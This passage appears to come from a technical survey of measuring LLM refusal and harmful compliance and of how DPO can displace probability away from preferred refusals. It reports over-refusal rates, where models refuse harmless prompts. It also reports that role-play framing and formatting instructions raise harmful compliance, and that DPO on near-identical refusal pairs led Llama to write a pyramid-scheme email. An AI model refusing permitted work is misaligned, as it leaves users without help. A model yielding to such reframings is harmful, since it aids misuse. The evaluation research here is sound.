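HarmBench has 400 harmful requests in its test set, and researchers use it mainly to compare attacks on models with defences against them. Its judge is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to decide whether an answer is harmful. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests and a judge that scores how harmful each answer is from 0 to 1. WildGuard is a moderation model with its own labelled data. It separately classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal, so it can measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

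*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything. People labelled every answer as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In a partial refusal, a model might refuse to help with "killing time" at an airport and then suggest ways to pass the time. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%.

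OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues had one model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models considered safe. About 1,000 of these, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models, form a hard subset. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues scored responses to the full set by searching for refusal phrases, and used GPT-4 to judge responses to the hard and harmful sets. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts labelled safe are harmful. The share may well be higher in the hard subset, because selecting prompts that strong models refuse also selects harmful prompts mislabelled as safe.

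### Which tests are still informative in 2026

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran ten tests, including XSTest, the hard subset of OR-Bench, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, on six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the six. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one.

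| Test | Prompts used | Type of request | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Harmless | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | Harmless | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | Harmless | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Harmful | 80.8% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench | 191 | Harmful | 59.7% | 98.4% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, since their refusal counts range only from one to seven. It may still be useful for small open models, where Al Hasan and Biswas found over-refusal rates of up to 11%. FalseReject (2025) and the hard subset of OR-Bench leave much more room to detect a change.

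The low refusal rates on the harmful tests are misleading because some providers run a separate filter in front of the model. Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote refusals to 59.7% of the HarmBench prompts, and the filter stopped another 34.6% before the model could finish an answer. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the filter accounted for nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals. To measure the effect of DPO, a developer should test the checkpoints from before and after DPO without a filter. The complete product should be tested separately.

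Models now refuse most plain harmful requests, so newer work uses more varied wording and longer conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced XSB, with 580 safe and unsafe prompts, and MS-XSB, with 30 multi-turn scenarios. SORRY-Bench remains useful for its range of topics and its 8,800 reworded versions of requests.

An overall compliance rate depends heavily on the mix of topics tested. In tests of open models, *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found compliance rates ranging from 14.7% for requests about trafficking to 85.7% for requests about surveillance. A test split equally between those two topics would give an overall rate of about 50%, while one with nine trafficking prompts for every surveillance prompt would give about 22%. Results should therefore include a breakdown by topic.

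### Refusal phrases and judge models

The cheapest way to count refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". Cui and colleagues found that this differed from GPT-4's verdicts by only 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points on two models from 2024. It works less well on newer models, whose refusals are less formulaic. In Jordan's tests, phrase matching overcounted GPT-5 mini's refusals (32.8%, against 20.9% according to the judges) because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It undercounted Opus 5's refusals (7.0% against 11.5%) because that model refused in a more conversational style.

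Because DPO changes how a model writes, phrase matching can show a change in the refusal rate even when the model refuses the same requests as before.

Xie and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely several scoring methods agreed with human labels on 4,400 answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
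| Keyword matching | 0.37 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on SORRY-Bench labels | 0.81 |

Xie and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral had an advantage because it was trained on labels for the same requests, while the HarmBench and WildGuard models were trained on other definitions of harm. The comparison still shows that a small model can judge well after training on the right labels. The fine-tuned Mistral took about 11 seconds to judge the whole benchmark, while GPT-4o took more than four minutes. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its kappa to 0.75. Some smaller judges did worse than chance because they refused to evaluate harmful text.

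A classifier that detects harm can't measure over-refusal. A refusal to explain how to gut a fish is unhelpful but harmless, so the classifier correctly labels it safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tried one such classifier, Llama Guard 3, on XSTest and found that, for fine-tuned models, it usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching did.

### How often judges are wrong

Judge models agree about refusals much more than they agree about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges label the same answers, and the over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99 across models and tests, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's labels gave a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the other's 1.12%. Most disagreements involved answers with disclaimers or indirect help. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*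 (2026) reports the same pattern with other judges. Three additional judges agreed with the study's main refusal judge on 94% to 95% of answers, but with its separate harmful compliance judge on only 85% to 91%.

When harmful answers are rare, two judges can agree on most answers but still disagree on many of the harmful ones. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers, with a kappa of 0.67. One flagged 21 answers as unsafe and the other flagged 19. These figures imply that both judges flagged only 14 of the 26 answers that at least one of them flagged. The judges in *Unpredictable Safety* agreed on almost the same share of answers, 94.9%, but their kappa was 0.90 because harmful answers were much more common.

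*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to ordinary harmful requests. The study included only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily, and most of the answers came from deliberate attacks, so these figures aren't general error rates. The results still show that people need to check flagged answers. A vote among several judges is not enough, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

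The effect of these errors on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the true harmful compliance rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose that the true rate of harmful compliance $p$ is 1%, the judge's sensitivity $s$ is 80% and its false-alarm rate $f$ is 2%. The measured rate is then 2.8%, and about seven in ten flagged answers are false alarms. If DPO raises the true rate to 3%, the measured rate rises to 4.3%, which understates the regression but shows its direction correctly. If instead the true rate stays at 1%, but DPO makes the answers longer and the judge's false-alarm rate rises to 4%, the measured rate becomes 4.8%. This looks like a larger regression than in the first case, even though the true rate has not changed.

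A developer should therefore have people label a sample of answers from both checkpoints, without telling them which checkpoint wrote each one. The sample should include some answers that the judge did not flag, because any harmful answers it missed will be among them. It should also cover the topics that matter to the developer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges weaker on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence.

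### Requests with a fictional frame or formatting instructions

A test that uses only plain harmful requests can miss a regression. If both the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model refuse nearly all of them, the measured change is close to zero. Real users often add context or instructions, such as a story in which a character needs the information, or a required length, tone and layout for the answer. These additions can change whether the model refuses, even though the request is just as harmful.

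Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that Olmo 2 7B's harmful compliance rose sharply from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO model when requests included a formatting instruction, but not when they didn't.

Role-play framing affects some models much more than others. When Xie and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests as role play, compliance rose by 30 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 19 for Vicuna 7B and only 5 for GPT-4o, and fell by 4 for Llama 3 8B. Adding technical terms raised compliance for all eight models tested, by 8 to 19 points, while turning commands into questions lowered it for most of them. Compliance rates measured with one wording therefore can't be assumed to hold for others. These comparisons used finished models, so they don't show what DPO contributed.

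The simplest remedy is to test each harmful request in four versions: plain, with a formatting instruction, with a fictional frame, and with both. If the DPO model complies more often than the SFT checkpoint only when the request has a fictional frame, the developer can look for the cause in how DPO changed the model's response to fictional framing.

The test also needs harmless requests with the same frames. Otherwise, a developer could fix the regression by training the model to refuse fiction in general, and results on the harmful requests would only improve. OR-Bench is not well suited to detecting this over-refusal, because Cui and colleagues instructed the model generating its prompts to avoid fictional framing. XSTest helps a little, because it includes safe questions about violence in video games and private details of fictional characters.

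### Sampling error for rare failures

A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests could still have a failure rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. In general, zero failures in $n$ independent prompts gives an upper limit of roughly $3/n$ on the failure rate, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

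Comparing two checkpoints is harder still. If the SFT checkpoint complies with none of the 300 requests and the DPO model complies with five, McNemar's test gives a two-sided p-value of 6%. If the DPO model complies with six, the p-value is 3%. With numbers this small, a developer should read the new harmful answers whether or not the test is significant, since one of them may be serious enough to block a release.

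Sampling many answers per prompt helps less than the total suggests. Goodfire used 120 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each. That makes 12,000 answers but not 12,000 independent tests, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. On one prompt, for example, the DPO model complied in 95% of samples. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, the sample carries about as much information on the average rate as

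$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{120\times100}{1+99\,\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 238. At a compliance rate of 30%, the standard error would then be 3.0 percentage points, while treating all 12,000 answers as independent would give 0.4. A correct interval comes from working out the compliance rate for each prompt and then resampling whole prompts.

In Jordan's data, adding new prompts reduced the margin of error more than collecting more answers per prompt. With 60 prompts, going from one answer per prompt to ten narrowed the margin of error on one measured effect from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With ten answers per prompt, going from 10 prompts to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7 points.

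Repeated samples still help find occasional failures, which matter because a user can ask again. If a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, a single sample will probably miss it, but 100 samples have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A developer can report both the average compliance rate and the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer, along with the number of samples per prompt, since the second figure rises with it.

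### Safe completions and the severity of harm

All these measures are harder to apply when the best answer is neither full help nor a refusal. Many questions in biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning that the same information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training to deal with such requests. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to either comply or refuse, gave full technical details when asked a neutrally worded question about igniting a compound used in fireworks, but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

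Safe-completion training judges the harm in the model's answer instead of whether the model refused. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a reward of

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $s$ is a safety score and $h$ a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. A seriously harmful answer has a safety score of zero and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it is unhelpful. The model can do better by giving general information that stays within the safety policy, or by explaining why it can't help and suggesting a safe alternative.

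Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training: one was trained to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the refusal-trained model's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

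GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method, scored 9 points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use requests and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its failures were also less severe. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the method's effect.

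The main change when evaluating a DPO model is to score severity separately. Two checkpoints can have the same harmful compliance rate while one gives vague hints and the other gives working instructions. The developer should report severe answers as a share of all harmful requests, not just of unsafe answers. If DPO raises the number of unsafe answers from 10 to 20 and four are severe in both cases, the severe share of unsafe answers falls from 40% to 20%, even though the number of severe answers hasn't changed.

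Helpfulness on dual-use requests also needs a separate score, because the usual refusal labels treat partial help inconsistently. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question began with an apology, declined to give specifications and then offered safe forms of help. Phrase matching would count this as a refusal, and so might a human following the XSTest rules, which class an answer that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal. That rule is sensible for a harmless question about gutting fish, but it would penalise a good answer to a dual-use question. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals, so such answers will probably become more common.

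Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness only on safe answers, so that useful instructions for causing harm would not raise the average. This can make comparisons between checkpoints unfair. If the DPO model answers the most difficult requests unsafely and the SFT model answers them safely, only the SFT model's average includes them. A fairer comparison uses only requests that both models answered safely and reports how many were excluded.

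## Why training can make the preferred answer less likely

DPO can make a model comply with more harmful requests even when its developer meant every preference pair to teach refusal. One explanation is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers become less likely while the loss falls. Whether this does harm depends on which answers become more likely instead.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the chosen answer is "I can't help with that". The model stays as safe as before if probability moves from this answer to "I won't help with that", but becomes less safe if it moves to a phishing email. The loss may be the same in both cases.

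### A three-token example

To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It also stores an output vector for every token. The model scores a token by multiplying the token's output vector and the hidden state entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives their dot product. A token with score $s$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{s}$.

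Consider a model with only three tokens, whose output vectors are (0, 2) for No, (−1, 2) for Never and (3, 0) for Yes. If the hidden state is (0, 2), No and Never both score 4 and Yes scores 0, so No and Never are equally likely and Yes is very unlikely.

DPO now trains the model to prefer No to Never. To keep the example simple, we let only the hidden state change. The gap between the two scores grows fastest when the hidden state moves in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which is (1, 0).

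| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes | Loss with a beta of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% | 0.693 |
| (1, 2) | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 0.644 |
| (2, 2) | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.7% | 0.598 |

The loss keeps falling, and No ends up about seven times as likely as Never, but the model now answers Yes 87% of the time. No and Never have the same second entry, which carries the negative meaning in this example, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels it. Only the first entry remains, and moving the hidden state in that direction favours Yes the most.

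"No" gains probability at first and loses it only later, so stopping early would have avoided the damage in this example. But a developer can't tell from the numbers alone whether displacement is harmful. If the third token were "Nope" instead of "Yes" and had the same output vector, every figure in the table would be the same, but the displacement would be benign.

### Experiments with single-token answers

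Earlier researchers attributed displacement to models that were too small, interference between many training examples, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary for displacement to occur. They trained models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model would say a given statement. The chosen and rejected answers were one token each. Each run had 100 steps of DPO with a beta of 0.1. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over the runs with a stable loss.

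| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Fall in chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% to 27% | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes; variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% to 77% | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah; variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | Variants of Yes |
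| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never; variants of Sure |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability moved to variants of the chosen answer that differed only in capital letters or a leading space, which is harmless. When the answers had similar meanings, some of the probability moved to tokens that meant the opposite of the chosen answer.

These reversals did not last. In the OLMo runs trained to prefer No to Never, Yes had gained an average of 40 percentage points after five steps, but by step 100 almost all the probability had gone to variants of No. In the Gemma runs with the same pair, and in the Llama runs trained to prefer Sure to Yes, the chosen token itself was more than 80 points above its starting value by step 100. The early phase may still matter because an ordinary DPO run trains on each pair only once or a few times, not 100 times in a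 row.

Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, though only Gemma then moved towards an opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues also proved a theorem about how fast the chosen token's probability changes at any moment in training. Similarity between the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens pushes it down, and so do likely tokens whose output vectors point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. How well a token matches that direction also determines how much probability it gains, as with Yes in the example. Other terms push the chosen token's probability up, so it falls only if the downward terms outweigh them. The proof treats hidden states as numbers that training can adjust directly, but in a real model they depend on weights that all prompts share.

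### The CHES score

In longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden states along the way. The theorem for this case compares every hidden state in the chosen answer with every hidden state in the rejected answer, and also with the others in the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues simplified it into a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}\Big\|^2.$$

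Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden state after the prompt $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen answer $y_w$, and $|y_w|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term measures how closely the two answers' summed hidden states align, and the second subtracts the squared norm of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and it predicts more displacement.

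Computing the CHES score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. The score is an approximation because the theorem multiplies each comparison by a coefficient between −2 and 2, while CHES sets every coefficient to one. Across the models and datasets tested, about 69% of the coefficients were positive.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. On UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring groups always produced more displacement, and training on the lowest-scoring groups made the chosen answers more likely. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the last hidden states, did not predict displacement.

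The score partly reflects answer length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. The comparison did not include a simple difference in length as a predictor, so it doesn't show how well length alone predicts displacement.

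Razin and colleagues selected safety data using a length-normalised version of the score, which replaces each sum with an average. If the average hidden state is (1, 0) for the chosen answer and (0.9, 0.3) for the rejected one, the normalised score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If the rejected answer's average is (0, 1) instead, the score is 0 − 1 = −1. A filter that keeps low-scoring pairs would drop the first pair before the second.

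### How training to refuse lowered refusal rates

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two finished chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They took 435 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and trained on 85% of them. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both were of the same type, a reward model was used to choose between them.

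After one pass through the data, about a dozen training steps, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out requests. Nothing in the procedure rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain these declines.

The likely cause is that the answers in many pairs were too similar. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. In one pair, Llama had refused twice, in slightly different words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. DPO trained it towards one refusal and away from the other. As with No and Never, most of what the two answers had in common cancelled out, including the fact that both refused, and after training Llama wrote the email.

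The CHES scores fit this account. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell both times. The drop after training on two refusals is stronger evidence of displacement, because a chosen answer that complies with a harmful request can teach compliance without any displacement.

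They compared three remedies. The first added a retention term to the loss. The second trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, roughly 18 pairs. The third replaced the data with human-labelled answers from other models, always with a refusal as the chosen answer and a non-refusal as the rejected one.

| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen answers, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusals |
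|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with a retention term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the retention term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

The filtered data increased refusals more than the retention term did, but it didn't prevent displacement, since the chosen answers still became much less likely. Filtering probably worked because the remaining pairs contrasted refusal with compliance, so the probability lost by one refusal went to other refusals.

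The comparison did not include a model trained on a random 5% of the pairs, the same number as in the filtered set, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought back the fall in refusals. The runs on the original pairs used the highest learning rate at which the loss still improved, five times the rate used for the human-labelled pairs. A lower rate might have caused a smaller fall in refusals even without filtering. The experiment also measured only refusals of harmful requests, so the filtered models may have refused more harmless ones too.

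These results on two small models from 2024 show that DPO on nearly identical refusals can undo safety training, but not how often it does so in larger runs with mixed data.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different account of where the probability goes. They looked at what happens when training pushes down a single token. Because probabilities come from $e^{s}$ divided by a total, a small training step that lowers the log-probability of the rejected token changes the scores as follows:

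$$\Delta s_{\text{rejected}}=-\eta\,(1-\pi_{\text{rejected}}),\qquad \Delta s_i=+\eta\,\pi_i\ \text{ for every other token } i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\pi_i$ is the current probability of token $i$. Tokens that are already likely get the largest boost. The table shows the results for four tokens with a step size of 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
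|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains ten points, mostly at the expense of B and C. If B is the preferred answer, it becomes less likely even though training never pushed it down. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected token was already unlikely. Pushing down A, which was likely, spreads probability over all the other tokens instead.

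This could help explain why on-policy pairs often work better than off-policy ones, whose rejected answers tend to be unlikely, like D.

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, every type of answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen answers and rewordings of them. They also added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the chosen answer, given the tokens before it. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, because probability had moved to the tokens that were already the most likely. They suggest this may be why some models start to repeat phrases after preference training.

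They also tried fine-tuning the model on both the rejected and the chosen answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers would be less unlikely when DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, the resulting model did slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. They did not test whether this method also protects benchmark scores or refusals.

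Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also pushes the chosen token up. They prove that the chosen token never loses probability if the hidden state is fixed and each answer is a single token, because the upward push on the chosen token changes every other score by $-\eta\,\pi_i$, which exactly cancels the squeeze. In the three-token example, "No" lost probability only because the hidden state moved.

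However, the pushes cancel only if both tokens follow the same text. After the first token where two long answers differ, the pushes apply to different contexts and no longer cancel directly. Squeezing may therefore contribute to displacement in long answers, even though it cannot cause displacement in the simplest case. Some later papers, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, use the two terms interchangeably. It is clearer to use "displacement" for the observed fall in probability and "squeezing" for one possible cause.

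*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the drop in the preferred answer's probability to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often doesn't reduce it enough. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that probability falls most sharply for answers that were already unlikely.

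On-policy data is not a safe default under either theory. The pairs that lowered Llama's refusal rate were on-policy. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, two answers sampled from it will usually both be refusals. Sampling from the model therefore avoids very unlikely rejected answers but creates pairs that are too similar.

### The 3D-properties

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes three tendencies of DPO. The probability of rejected answers drops drastically. Training then degrades into suppressing rejected answers and does little to make the chosen ones more likely. Probability also spreads to answers that are not in the preference data.

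Their argument starts from how sensitive the loss is to each answer's probability. Writing $\pi^+$ for the probability of the chosen answer and $\pi^-$ for that of the rejected one, they show that

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial\pi^-}{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

If the chosen answer has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.1%, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to an equal change in the chosen answer's. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

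DPO pushes the log-probabilities of the two answers with equal strength. Its loss is more sensitive to changes in a small probability than in a large one, but this overstates the imbalance because training changes the model's weights, not the probabilities directly. The same change in a token's score moves a small probability by much less than a large one, which offsets the extra sensitivity.

This objection does not apply to a simpler asymmetry. A log-probability can't rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that a model can therefore keep reducing the loss by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the chosen answer also becomes less likely, as long as the chosen answer's probability does not approach zero too. They propose a loss that limits how much the model can gain in this way.

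Yan and colleagues illustrated the three tendencies with a small neural network that had four prompts and ten possible answers. The chosen answers first became more likely and then less likely, as No did in the three-token example, while the two answers outside the preference data gained probability. The effect was weaker when the rejected answers started out with a high probability, as they do in on-policy data. A real model has far more than ten possible answers, and the unseen ones include many good ones, so dispersion need not be harmful.

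### Later evidence, and what displacement leaves unexplained

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives stronger evidence that likelihood falls than that safety is lost. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both chosen and rejected answers became much less likely on test prompts as well as training prompts. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a model can rank more pairs correctly than its reference model while both answers lose probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) treats displacement as an established problem and looks for losses that avoid it. None of these papers repeats the refusal experiment on a newer model.

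The role of similar pairs is less settled. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) says only that displacement is related to pairs whose two answers look similar to the model, and argues that such pairs may still contain useful information. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another reason why the preferred answer's probability can fall. In its analysis, DPO makes an answer more likely only if the answer's true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance the model currently implies, so some falls correct an overestimate. For example, if the model implies that an answer will win 90% of the time but people would choose it only 70% of the time, training lowers its probability.

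In contrast to the SORRY-Bench experiment, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes models trained with DPO to prefer refusals to harmful compliance in Hausa, a West African language. The models still refused every harmful prompt, and their rate of false refusals fell to 11%, as Razin and colleagues' account would predict for pairs that contrast the two behaviours. But 94% to 95% of the refusals were of low quality, whereas 32% to 45% had been of medium or high quality after supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO had taught the models when to refuse but made them write worse refusals, which a refusal rate would not show.

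Displacement also does not explain some capability losses. In Yuan's runs, accuracy on the routing task collapsed even though the chosen answers in the preference data stayed about as likely as before. The correct routing labels lost 1.47 in log-probability per token, making each token about 77% less likely on average. The loss was only 0.15 on the extraction task, where accuracy held up. The retention term acted on the recorded answers in the preference data, but the damage occurred on other prompts.

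Many DPO runs improve a model despite displacement. The log-probability of a chosen answer measures the likelihood of one exact sequence of words, which the model would rarely have produced anyway. How often users see a good answer depends on the total probability of all good answers. On the filtered SORRY-Bench data, the chosen refusals became about a trillion times less likely for Llama on average, yet Llama refused more often because other refusals had become more likely.

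The harm therefore depends on how many answers are acceptable. An open-ended request has many, so the lost probability has a good chance of going to one of them. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement there does harm. They suggest this is why several earlier studies found lower mathematics scores after DPO. The drop isn't inevitable, since DPO raised Tülu 3 8B's score on school mathematics problems by more than five points.

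A developer should log the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, because the margin between them doesn't show when both have fallen. If the chosen answers are becoming less likely, the developer should then sample new answers from the model to see what has replaced them. For safety pairs, these samples can show whether the model still refuses in different words or has begun to comply.

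## Capability gains and losses in actual training runs

In recent open runs with published checkpoints, DPO raised far more benchmark scores than it lowered. The losses were usually limited to one or two kinds of task. In 2024 the worst losses were in school mathematics. In 2025 and 2026 they were more often in following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

### Mathematics losses in 2024

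*SimPO* (2024) reports some of the clearest early losses. Meng, Xia and Chen proposed a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and compared it with other methods, including DPO, after training on general chat prompts. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K from about 46% to 39%, and SimPO lowered it to about 32%. Starting from Meta's finished Llama 3 8B Instruct, each method lowered it from about 69% to 50%. Yet the average over six tests moved by less than two points each time, largely because scores rose on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from answers in a form that the scorer couldn't read.

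*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general domains. Better preference data had a larger effect, adding up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness.

### Gains from pairs of weak answers

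In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argued that a preference pair can improve a model that already writes better answers than both in the pair, as long as one is clearly better than the other. They started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and built roughly 265,000 pairs, without a judge to label them, using the prompts from Tülu 3's own preference data. The chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B, a model about as capable as the checkpoint, and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

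| Test | What it covers | SFT checkpoint | DPO on weak pairs | DPO on Tülu 3's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
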